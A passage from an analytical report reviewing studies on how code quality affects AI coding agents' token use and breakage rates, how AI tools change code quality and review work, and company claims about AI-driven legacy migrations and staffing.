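Clean-ups had opposite effects in two of the tasks. One program had two functions several hundred lines long, with a branch for every type of instruction. The clean-up replaced each with a short function that called about ten named helpers. The agent could then search for the right name instead of reading the whole function, and used 35% fewer input tokens, although the files were no shorter. In the other program, the clean-up added helpers around the central logic but left that logic as it was. The agent had more places to look and used 8% more tokens.

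A 7% saving in tokens is worth little money. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, so a 7% saving would be about $60 per developer per month, assuming that costs fall in proportion to tokens.

The equal pass rates are the more credible half of the result, because SonarSource would have gained more from the opposite finding. But they come from one agent and one model, on tasks that it nearly always completed, and the pass rates for the two versions might differ on harder tasks. A weaker model, Haiku 4.5, failed too often for the researchers to compare its token use. They also did not check whether the agent broke any of the programs' existing tests.

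### Refactoring by weaker and stronger models

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* measures how often AI breaks working code. Borg and colleagues asked language models to refactor 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines, taken from a collection of programming-contest entries. Half the programs were Healthy on the CodeHealth scale and half were below that level. The researchers then reran each program's tests and counted the program as broken if any test failed.

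| Model | Broken, Healthy code | Broken, other code | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 (IBM) | 54% | 63% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17%, not significant |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% | 27%, not significant |

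The first five are mid-sized models that a firm can run on its own computers. The last two rows aren't enough evidence to conclude that bad code doesn't affect stronger models. To save money, the researchers gave Claude only 1,000 of the programs, and Claude Code broke 19 Healthy ones and 26 others. These counts are compatible with anything from 59% fewer breakages in Healthy code to 31% more.

Clean code may therefore reduce breakages by the same proportion for strong and weak models, but it prevents fewer breakages as models improve. For every 100 programs, Healthy code prevented about 15 breakages with Gemma and about one with Claude Code.

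Another reason Claude Code broke few programs is that it made small changes. It often only renamed variables and tidied the layout, and it left the CodeHealth score unchanged in 60–70% of the programs that still worked. The experiment also barred it from running commands, so it could not test its changes. Agents used at work can normally run tests, which would probably help them catch some of their mistakes.

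CodeHealth scores are related to the average risk of breakage but are of very little use for predicting whether a particular file will break. Borg and colleagues trained simple models to predict breakages from the CodeHealth score, the program's length and the AI's uncertainty about the text. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Contest programs are a poor substitute for legacy systems. People write them quickly to solve one puzzle and have little reason to make them easy to change. Each program fits in one file and comes with carefully designed tests. In a thirty-year-old billing system, a change can break a file that the model never read, and there may be no test to reveal it. The sample also contained few very bad files, since scores clustered near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. The penalty in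 legacy code could be much larger than 15–30%, but this experiment can't measure it.

### Review costs and the length of files

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues tested whether agents use more tokens when they review bad code. One of the four researchers works for CodeScene. They used 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 open-source projects. Four AI reviewers examined each one for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent fixed the problems they reported. The researchers repeated this with three models.

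The study was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers published their hypothesis and planned analysis in advance. They filed the plan a day after the first review agents had started, but say they had not looked at any of the results. Their model was

log(tokens) = α + β·health + γ·log(changed lines) + language + repository + ε

where health is the average CodeHealth score of the changed files. The estimate of −0.049 for Qwen means 4.8% fewer tokens per extra point. Including the number of changed lines makes the comparison one between pull requests of the same size.

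Two failed pilots had shown that this control matters. The first found a strong link between CodeHealth and token use, but its pull requests to healthy code were also the small ones. In the second, the link disappeared, but 12 of the 13 pull requests to unhealthy code came from one repository, so the pilot mostly measured that project. For the main study, the researchers balanced the sample by pull request size and limited how many pull requests each repository could contribute.

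The registered analysis found savings for all three models. The researchers then also controlled for the total length of the files, with these results:

| Model | Tokens per extra CodeHealth point | Also controlling for file length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −6.1% | −0.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 | −4.8% | −2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −3.5% | +1.8% |

No figure in the last column differs significantly from zero. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group, and the reviewing agents could read at most 500 lines at a time. In this sample, CodeHealth and file length measure nearly the same thing.

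The researchers argue that long files are part of what makes code unhealthy, so controlling for length removes some of the effect they wanted to measure. That argument is reasonable for a file that grew because nobody split it up, but not for a long data table or a generated file. Either way, a clean-up that raises the score without shortening files may not make reviews any cheaper.

Length may not be the whole explanation. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found that less healthy Java and C++ programs took more input tokens than healthier ones with the same number of lines. These were again contest programs, and the models only wrote tests for them.

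In the registered analysis, agents used 22–35% fewer tokens to review a typical healthy pull request (a score of 9.7) than a typical unhealthy one (2.8). They wrote about as many comments on both, but the researchers did not check whether the comments were correct. The Qwen result depends on pull requests where an agent got stuck in a loop during review. Without them, the saving per point of the score falls to about 2.6% and is no longer significant. People's review time is the bottleneck in the company records, so using fewer tokens would save labour only if it also saved some of that time.

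### Broken tests and outdated instructions

Quality also includes whether the code works and whether its documentation is correct, and these may matter more to an agent than tidiness. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) examines 1,996 follow-up tasks that agents attempted both in code that an agent had already changed and in the developers' own version. In 68% of these tasks, the earlier agent's code failed tests that it should have passed. The next agent rarely repaired those failures, and it succeeded less often on its task. Where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did as well as in the developers' version.

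Outdated instructions had a milder effect in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a study of the files that tell agents how to work in a project. A stale line led agents to search a folder that no longer existed, or to run a test command that tested nothing and still reported success. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but the amount of extra work varied by model. A team that tracks only whether agents finish their tasks would not notice the problem.

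### New projects and old ones

Company records suggest much larger differences than these experiments do. The Stanford Software Engineering Productivity Research Group analyses the version-control records of firms that volunteer to take part. According to its *Impact of AI on Engineering Productivity* (2025), more than 600 organisations and 120,000 engineers have done so since 2022. The group had panels of 10 to 15 experts judge code changes on criteria such as complexity and writing time. It then trained a model to reproduce these judgements, so its measure of output is an estimate of the work in each change.

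Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, a conference talk, presented the group's estimates for 136 teams at 27 companies:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | +30–40% | +10–15% |
| Old projects | +15–20% | +0–10% |

The difficulty of the task matters about as much as the age of the project, since simple work in old code gained more than complex work in new code. Gains also depended on the programming language. In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, the slides for a later talk, complex tasks gained 10–15% in popular languages such as Python but changed by between −5% and +5% in languages such as COBOL.

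Going by the table, firms can get quite different gains from the same tools. For example, a start-up might spend 40% of its time on simple new work, 30% on complex new work, 20% on simple old work and 10% on complex old work. If the gain for each kind of work is in the middle of its range, the start-up's output would rise by about 22%. A bank that spends 5%, 5%, 40% and 50% of its time on the same four kinds of work would gain about 12%.

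These are rough numbers, which Denisov-Blanch calls "orientative guidelines", and the later slides give slightly different ranges for simple new work. The data go up to the first quarter of 2025, before coding agents were common. The group's talks also include a curve in which gains fall steeply as the codebase grows from a thousand lines to ten million, but Denisov-Blanch describes it as illustrative, so it is a hypothesis rather than a measurement.

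The results come from talks and slides, which give rounded ranges without confidence intervals. *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews*, a paper cited in the slides, covers the scoring model, not the effects of AI. The slides put the current model's correlation with expert panels above 0.85.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which Denisov-Blanch co-wrote, comes closest to a published test. In that study, the gain in pull requests was much larger in repositories created since 2022 than in the older code, which includes a Ruby system first written in 2012. The difference is statistically significant, and agents had not closed the gap by April 2026, when the records end. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers on large, mature projects, also fits this pattern.

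### The cleanliness index

The Stanford group had a more direct measure of quality by the time of a second talk in 2025. *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (2025) compares 46 teams that used AI with 46 similar teams that did not. The median gain was about 10% in July 2025. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles grew from 4.8 percentage points in April 2023 to 19 in July 2025, according to the slides.

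To explain why some teams gained more from AI, the group built an experimental index that combines tests, types (labels that state what kind of data each piece of code handles), documentation, modularity and code quality into a score from 0 to 1. Differences in this score statistically accounted for 40% of the variation in gains between teams (an R-squared of 0.40). This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.63, which is strong for this kind of data. A team's token use was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of about 0.20.

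Denisov-Blanch did not say how many teams the 0.40 is based on. If it was based on the 46 teams with AI, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.61. The index also combines factors that the experiments separate. A team could score well because of its tests, which let an agent check its own work, even if its functions are long and tangled.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in model strength probably explain why Borg and colleagues found more failures in bad code while Trivedi and Schmitt did not. A weak model breaks the program there, while a stronger one completes the task but may need more steps. *Triage* (2026) proposes sending tasks in clean code to cheap models and the rest to expensive ones. It assumes that clean code helps mid-sized models but not the strongest ones, and works out when this routing would be cost-effective, but doesn't test the proposal.

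The review study provides little support for that assumption. Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable of its three models, still used fewer tokens in healthier code. Its saving was the smallest of the three in the main study but the largest in the last pilot, so the ranking may be noise. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not test flagship models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Tests passed and tokens used measure an agent's run, while the Stanford figures measure a whole team's output, which reflects the time people spend explaining, checking and redoing work. The choice of measure can change the result even within a single company. In a 350-person team that Denisov-Blanch describes, pull requests rose by 14% after the team adopted AI, but rework (changes to recently written code) rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level and estimated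 output grew by only 1%.

The experiments also leave out some of what makes old systems hard to work on. Trivedi and Schmitt gave both versions of a program the same architecture, so they could compare only the code inside it. Sturtevant linked developers' lower output to the connections between files but not to complicated functions. An experiment that kept the functions the same and untangled the connections might find a larger benefit for agents too. It could not recreate the unwritten rules that a company's staff have learned over twenty years, which are part of what "old" means in the Stanford table.

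In the field data, some of the apparent benefit of clean code probably comes from good management. Well-run teams are more likely to write tests and documentation, and also to train people to use AI and choose suitable tasks for it. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* lists strong testing and clear workflows among the conditions under which AI helps most, and these conditions tend to occur together. The comparison of old and new repositories within one company avoids most differences in management, but the newer code also uses newer technology.

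These findings suggest that ordinary untidiness in a codebase makes a good agent use a few per cent more tokens but rarely makes it fail. Results differ widely between projects, but cleanliness is only one of several causes, and nobody has yet separated its effect from the others.

### What AI adds to the case for a clean-up

In the example based on Sturtevant's data, a redesign saved a firm with 100 developers 7.5 developer-years annually and paid for itself in four years. If the firm spent $856 per developer per month on tokens, using 7% fewer would save it about another $72,000 a year. That is probably less than the cost of one American developer, so it hardly changes the calculation.

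A clean-up would be worth much more if it let AI help as much as it does in new projects. In the Stanford table, AI raises productivity on complex work by about 5% in old projects and 12.5% in new ones, at the midpoint of each range. If the redesign closed that gap, the firm would gain the equivalent of another seven developers, and the redesign would pay for itself in about two years. Closing the gap is an optimistic assumption, because tidying a system doesn't replace its outdated technology or write down what only its maintainers know. A firm could test the assumption cheaply by cleaning up a few randomly chosen modules and comparing how long developers using AI then take to make changes there and in the rest of the code.

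## How AI tools affect the quality of code

Cleaning up code is worthwhile only if it stays clean, and agents now write about half of new code. AI tools could increase a firm's future maintenance work by adding more code or by adding code that is harder to maintain. So far, there is much stronger evidence that they add more code than that the code is harder to maintain.

### A burst of output after adopting Cursor

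*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

To reduce activity bias, the researchers trained a model to predict which projects would adopt Cursor in a given month, using each project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. They matched each adopter with the three non-adopters in the same programming language whose predicted chance of adopting was closest. Some non-adopters matched several adopters, so the comparison group had 1,380 projects, fewer than three per adopter.

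In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison implied they otherwise would have, and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the gain in commits was 14.5%. After that, neither gain was statistically significant, but the rise in code-quality problems lasted. These are the average changes from adoption until August 2025:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
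| Commits | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% |
| Duplicated lines, as a share of the code | +7%, not significant |

The warnings and complexity scores are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as a project grows even if the new code is no worse than the old. He and colleagues attribute much of the increase to this growth. In a second analysis that held size and earlier activity constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%.

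In the upkeep example, doubling the team's output raised the number of developers it needed from 13 to 16. If the whole codebase also took 9% more upkeep, the team would need 17. With these numbers, the extra volume of code creates three jobs and its extra complexity creates one.

The evidence on copied code is weaker. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 sources, cites a report in which duplication rose between 2020 and 2024. The report is by GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis software. The trend alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise, and the Cursor study found no clear change in duplication.

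### How complexity slows later work

To test whether complexity slowed the projects down, He and colleagues estimated how it affected the number of lines added a month later. Leaving out the terms for project size and other factors, their model is

log(lines next month) = −0.718·log(complexity) + 1.044·Cursor

where Cursor is 1 after adoption and 0 before. Something unusual in a particular month could change both complexity and output. The researchers therefore used complexity from two and three months earlier to isolate the part that such an event couldn't have caused.

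According to these coefficients, doubling complexity cuts the next month's lines by about 39%, since 2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61. (The paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't match its own table.) The 42% rise in complexity the researchers measured would cut lines by about 22%. Using Cursor multiplies lines by e^1.044, or about 2.8, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain.

Complexity therefore explains only part of why the gain disappeared. He et al. suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, but developers are also more likely to edit configuration files when they are busy.

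The comparison projects may have used Copilot or chatbots, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where Cursor users made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increase.

### Problems that stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines individual commits instead of whole projects. It covers 302,600 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit has a visible trace of a tool such as Claude, Copilot or Cursor, for example a co-author credit. The researchers ran static-analysis tools on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it appeared on a line that the commit had changed.

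About 9% of the commits added at least one problem. Most were code smells:

| Type | New problems | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every kind of error at once, which can hide bugs |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a variable that the code never defines |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path in a way that could let an attacker reach other files |

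The correctness problems came from only 1,650 commits, an average of about 18 problems per commit.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). Problems therefore seem to either disappear early or stay for a long time, though the older commits also came from older tools. Some problems disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the file. The researchers checked 99 flagged problems by hand and found that 86% were real.

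The study does not compare AI-written code with human-written code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace and the researchers could not reliably identify commits written without it. It shows that AI tools introduce technical debt, but not whether developers would have introduced less without them.

### Agents compared with people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by five AI agents with 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for people's pull requests, 6.1% for those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the rate for people.

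Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request changed most. This method could count reverts of other work on the same file, which may be why the rates are so high. The human pull requests also came from 810 projects and the agents' from 2,807, so some of the gap between Codex and people may reflect differences between projects.

Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people's. The difference mostly reflects the size of the pull requests. Claude Code's median pull request was 495 lines long and the human median was 52, so both work out at roughly two and a half to three follow-up commits per pull request.

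About 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of people's. The figure for Claude Code was 9.5%, probably in part because its pull requests were so long. Kraishan concludes that the agents did not create a measurably greater maintenance burden per line than people did. The study's main weakness is that people choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give it the small, well-specified ones, its code will look good for reasons unrelated to the agent.

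### A year of changes at one company

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, by Google researchers (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026 at a large technology company that it does not name. As developers worked, the company's tools recorded whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code. The AI share of code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69% over the year.

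For changes in C++, a language that programmers use where speed matters, the researchers compared AI-written changes with human-written ones:

| Measure | AI relative to human |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block the change until someone resolves them | 1.92 times |
| Review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
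| Reverts after merging | about 0.9 times |

Tran and colleagues describe the review figures as unadjusted, and the AI-written changes were much larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33. Reviewers would presumably leave more comments on a longer change regardless of who wrote it. The 1.92 figure therefore measures how much more work an AI-written change gives its reviewers, but it is weak evidence of the quality of each line.

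After merging, AI-written code was slightly less likely to need reverting but used more computing resources. By early 2026, functions written mostly by AI used 1.31 times as much computing power as at the start of the period, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. For memory, the figures were 1.36 and 1.25. The two groups of functions may do different things, so AI may not have caused the whole gap.

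AI-written code contained about twice as many loops as human-written code and made far fewer calls to standard libraries. This probably adds maintenance work, because a team has to maintain the loops it writes but not the libraries. However, warnings about complicated control flow were slightly rarer in AI-written code (0.92 times as frequent), so the rise in complexity among the Cursor projects may not apply to companies with stricter review.

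In LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), engineers blame missing context for problems with AI code. Annie Vella of Westpac New Zealand points out that people, like AI, rewrite tools they don't know exist, but people can ask each other. Kelly Blincoe of the University of Auckland expects AI code to keep improving but still fit poorly into a system's architecture.

### More review for experienced developers

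This extra review work may fall mainly on the people who know the code best. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) tested this with the first preview of Copilot, which GitHub released in June 2021 with official support for five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022.

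Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. Rework per pull request, measured by commits added after submission, rose 2.4%. The most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

Extra review work can explain only a small part of the 19% drop. The researchers estimate that a typical core contributor reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews might take a couple of days, while 164 commits are about two months of that person's output.

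Grouping people by their earlier activity creates another problem, because someone who has just had an unusually busy year will tend to do less in the next one, with or without Copilot. The comparison with other languages removes this effect only if the researchers made it within each group of contributors, and it is unclear from their formula whether they did. They also couldn't observe who used Copilot. During the preview, access was mostly limited to Microsoft and GitHub employees and maintainers of popular projects, so many of the occasional contributors with the largest gains may not have had it.

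The result is therefore weak evidence about Copilot in 2021 and almost no direct evidence about today's agents. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Chen and Stratton's records also show slower reviews after firms adopted agents. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) cites a study of 567 pull requests by Claude Code in which people had to revise 45.1% of the merged ones. If AI helps junior developers submit more code, a team may need more of its senior developers' time even when it needs fewer developers in total.

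### Agents extending their own code

As agents write more of a codebase, they more often have to build on their own earlier work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, agents' success rate on follow-up tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. Most of the gap came from tests that the earlier changes had left failing rather than from untidy code.

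These were sequences of only three small tasks, and the developers' versions changed a median of 17 lines. Over longer sequences, the code itself seems to get worse. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests 15 models on programs that an agent has to extend repeatedly. No agent passed every stage of any problem, and the agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 human-maintained Python projects. Better instructions cut the wordiness by up to 35% at the start, but the code kept deteriorating as the agent extended it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* reaches a similar conclusion from two-step tasks, in which problems build up as later work reuses the first change.

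### Using AI to repair code

Agents can also clean up code, and may do it more cheaply than people. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), a study of open-source Java projects, reports that 26.1% of agents' commits explicitly aimed to restructure code. The structural improvements were small, and agents did not consistently reduce the number of code smells.

The commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a net improvement of under 2%. They also introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. AI tools seem to be better at routine tidying than at problems that require understanding how the program works.

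Agents might refactor code better if a tool told them what to fix. Hagatulah and colleagues had an agent refactor 24,620 programming-contest solutions twice, once using its own judgement and once with reports from an analysis tool made by CodeScene, which employs one of the three researchers. The researchers counted a refactoring as successful if the program's CodeHealth score rose and it still passed its tests, which the agent could not see. The reports raised the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points and led the agent to make structural changes instead of just renaming variables, but the agent used three to five times as many tokens.

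The researchers judged the agent by the same score it was optimising, so the real gain in maintainability may be smaller than measured. More importantly, the reports lowered the success rate on the worst code, which had starting scores below about 4.9 in C++ and 7.1 in Python, because the larger changes broke more programs. This is the code a firm would most want to clean up. However, the agent ran on a 30-billion-parameter open model, and a stronger model that could run the tests would probably break fewer programs.

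Feedback also helped in a small test by Tran and colleagues, in which an agent rewrote 50 C++ functions three times under each set of instructions. With specific advice on efficiency problems, the average number of warnings per function fell from 1.26 to 1.12. The average efficiency score rose from 0.29 to 0.39, on a scale where 0.5 means as efficient as the original. Even with the advice, the new version was worse than the original more often than it was better.

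In the upkeep example, AI that halved upkeep brought the team back to ten developers. None of these experiments supports a reduction that large, but none measured how long people took to maintain the repaired code.

### How old the evidence is

Much of this evidence comes from tools that few developers still use. The Copilot preview of 2021 is several generations old, and the Cursor projects and Kraishan's pull requests come mostly from the first year of coding agents. The commits that Liu and colleagues collected run to March 2026 and the company data runs to April, so both include newer models. But Tran and colleagues could not tell which model had written which code, so their averages may hide a large improvement during the year.

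*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have agents redo changes that developers made before 2021 and then compare the technical debt in the two versions. Giving agents and people the same tasks would remove the main weakness of Kraishan's study. But the original changes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the agents' code more similar to human code than it normally is.

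## Company reports: legacy migrations and job cuts

Companies have reported much larger figures than those found in any of the experiments, including thousands of years of labour saved and a workforce cut by 40%. Many of these companies sell AI tools or want to impress investors, and few describe what would have happened without AI. Their claims about migrations, which move old code to a newer language, library or system, are easier to check than their claims about layoffs.

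### Amazon's Java upgrades

In August 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that an AI assistant called Amazon Q had saved the company the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years by upgrading its programs to Java 17, a newer version of the Java language. According to the post, which Willison quotes, upgrading one application used to take about 50 developer-days and now took a few hours. Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. Developers still reviewed the generated changes, and accepted 79% of them without further edits. Cloud Wars reports that Jassy has also put the total number of upgraded applications at more than 30,000.

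The 4,500 years are Amazon's estimate of how long all the upgrades would have taken by hand; the company did not time the manual work. AWS, the part of Amazon that sells the assistant, explains the method in *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*. The company counted the dependencies it had migrated, meaning the outside packages that a program relies on, and assumed that a developer typically needs a day or more for each.

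That baseline is generous, because large firms already had other ways to do this kind of work. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's older, rule-based tools carried out huge migrations, including language version changes, at a fraction of the manual cost. If such tools could have done 80% of Amazon's job, the AI saved about 900 developer-years. Without the AI, Amazon might also have left some applications on the old version.

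The $260 million that Amazon often mentions alongside the developer-years is an annual saving in computing costs. Programs run faster on Java 17, so Amazon needed fewer machines, and a manual upgrade would have saved the same amount.

AWS's *One year. 4.5 billion lines of code. 1.6 million hours saved* reports that a later product, AWS Transform, saved thousands of customers a combined 810 developer-years in its first year, less than a fifth of what Amazon claims for itself. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Amazon has an unusually large amount of Java, but a typical customer should not expect savings on Amazon's scale. AWS says customers put the saved time into new products. It gives no figures for jobs cut or moved, either at those customers or at Amazon.

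### Migrations inside Google

Google's engineers have published more detail about their methods, which makes their estimates easier to judge:

| Migration | Size of the job | Claimed time saved | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity numbers from 32 to 64 bits | 39 kinds of number, 595 code changes | 50% | Estimate by the three developers who did it |
| Tests to a newer library | 5,359 files in three months | none given | |
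| Dates and times to a newer library | Unfinished | 89%, for small groups of files | Estimates by technical leads |
| Machine-learning models to a newer framework | Thousands of models, two of them timed | 84–88% | Hours of manual work against AI plus repairs |

The first row comes from *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Google was running out of 32-bit ID numbers for things such as users and advertising campaigns. An earlier migration of just one kind of ID had taken about two years by hand. In the new system, software searched the codebase for places that might need changing, a language model edited them, and automatic checks rejected edits that failed to compile or broke a test. Over twelve months, AI alone wrote 36% of the code changes, AI with human corrections wrote another 38%, and people wrote the rest.

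Ziftci and colleagues support the 50% estimate by pointing out that AI made 69% of the character edits. But the edits totalled only 93,574 characters, which a person could type in about a day. Most of the labour was in finding the right places to edit, checking the changes and getting them approved, which involved 306 reviewers from 149 teams. A saving of around half is plausible, but it was not measured, and the developers who estimated it had helped to shape the system.

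Engineers on the test migration in the second row also couldn't approve changes as fast as the AI produced them, so the team limited how many it sent out each week. About 87% of the AI's code went into the codebase unchanged.

Only the last row has timings. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that plans a migration, a second that assigns the steps and a third that writes the code. An expert took about 16 hours to migrate one YouTube model by hand and 32 hours to migrate another. Reviewing and repairing the agents' versions took about 2 and 5 hours respectively, a speedup of 6.4 to 8 times. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times.

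The timings stop when a model is ready to train, and many of the migrated models were not yet in use, so hidden errors could still add work. Coding may also be a small part of the job. Google expects that moving all its models by hand would take hundreds of expert engineering years. Even 5,000 models at 32 hours each would take only about 80 years, so the rest is presumably work such as debugging, rebuilding data pipelines and putting the models into service. The agents also did worst on the hardest cases, completing on average 59–65% of checklist items for the two largest test models, against 82–95% for the two smallest.

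None of the three papers reports a job cut. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues write that AI let a few engineers finish migrations that had been stuck for several years. Much of the labour saved was therefore work that Google's engineers had not been doing, so there were no jobs to cut.

### Cars, banks and COBOL

Mainframe programs written in COBOL are harder to migrate. ZenML's *Mainframe to Cloud Migration with AI-Powered Code Transformation* (2025) summarises a talk about Mercedes-Benz's global ordering system, which handles every vehicle order in 150 countries. The company and its contractor Capgemini used AI agents to convert the system's pricing service, 1.3 million lines of COBOL, to Java. They decided to try the conversion in February 2025, had a deployable version by May, and switched over in September without incident.

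People chose which part to convert, wrote examples of correct translations for the agents, and rewrote the database-reading code, which was too slow on the new machines. They also set up a gateway that sent the same requests to the old and new systems and compared the answers. Tuning and testing took four months, longer than the three months needed to produce the first installable version. Mercedes-Benz chose to run most of the ordering system's old code on new machines instead of translating it.

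The summary says that a manual conversion would normally take years, but it gives no labour hours for either method. The reported saving is in mainframe costs. Capgemini, which had maintained the system for more than 25 years, had an interest in presenting the project well. There is no information about what happened to the COBOL staff.

In January 2025, Morgan Stanley introduced a tool that reads old code and describes in plain English what it does, so that a developer can write a modern version. By June, the tool had covered nine million lines and saved 280,000 hours, according to the bank's technology chief, Mike Pizzi, in *How Morgan Stanley Tackled One of Coding's Toughest Problems* (Bousquette, 2025). He did not explain how the hours were calculated. The figure is about 2% of the working time of the bank's 15,000 developers over those five months.

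Pizzi said that the bank would write more code rather than employ fewer engineers. American Banker's *Morgan Stanley's Tech Chief Used AI to Crack a Major Coding Problem* reports that the bank had modernised 16 million lines by February 2026 and had about 16,000 developers. Pizzi said that many important projects had previously narrowly missed being chosen, and that there was demand for the work. This is consistent with elastic demand inside a firm, but a rounded headcount from one bank is weak evidence for it.

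The English descriptions of old code could matter more for jobs than the translation does. If any competent developer can find out what a 40-year-old program does, the few people who already know lose some of their bargaining power. Asa Kalavade, who runs AWS Transform, argues in ITPro's *‘You need those experts to even define what these transformations are’* that COBOL experts are not at risk. She may be right about the next few years, since people with that knowledge wrote the examples and checked the results at Mercedes-Benz.

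Published cases are mostly successes. According to CIO Dive, AWS promotes a project at Toyota Motor North America that it says converted more than 40 million lines of COBOL and was 50% faster. However, according to *CoSTAR* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of COBOL code, the US Department of Government Efficiency planned to use AI to move more than 60 million lines at the Social Security Administration within months, but the attempt failed after nearly a year.

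### One engineer instead of four

A migration is temporary, so staffing one with fewer engineers would not reduce headcount for good the way a smaller permanent team would. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, that managers had planned for four people over 18 weeks. In August and September 2025, a single senior engineer with AI agents finished it in nine weeks. One agent drafted requirements, another wrote specifications, and two wrote code and tests. The engineer supervised the business rules closely and left routine parts, such as message queues, to an autonomous agent.

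The project delivered five features of a digital signature platform. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code at first review without structural changes, all 113 integration tests passed, and testers found one accessibility defect. Staff costs were 60,000 reais instead of the planned 492,000, and AI tools cost another 5,000 to 7,000 reais.

Measuring against the planned 18 weeks overstates the time saved. The paper also reports that the four-person team normally delivered four or five features in 12 weeks. At that rate, five features would have taken 12 to 15 weeks, so the one-person team saved 25–40% of the time, not 50%. It still used less than a fifth of the labour the four-person team would have needed.

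The paper's other productivity measure is unusable. The paper reports that the effort per "complexity point" fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2 and calls this a 51% reduction, but it would be 75%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 2.2 as the number of points per hour, which would make the reduction 95%. An AI system assigned the points from written descriptions and gave none to some of the set-up work.

Several other limits matter for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement:

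- The engineer was one of the researchers, and there was no comparison team working at the same time.
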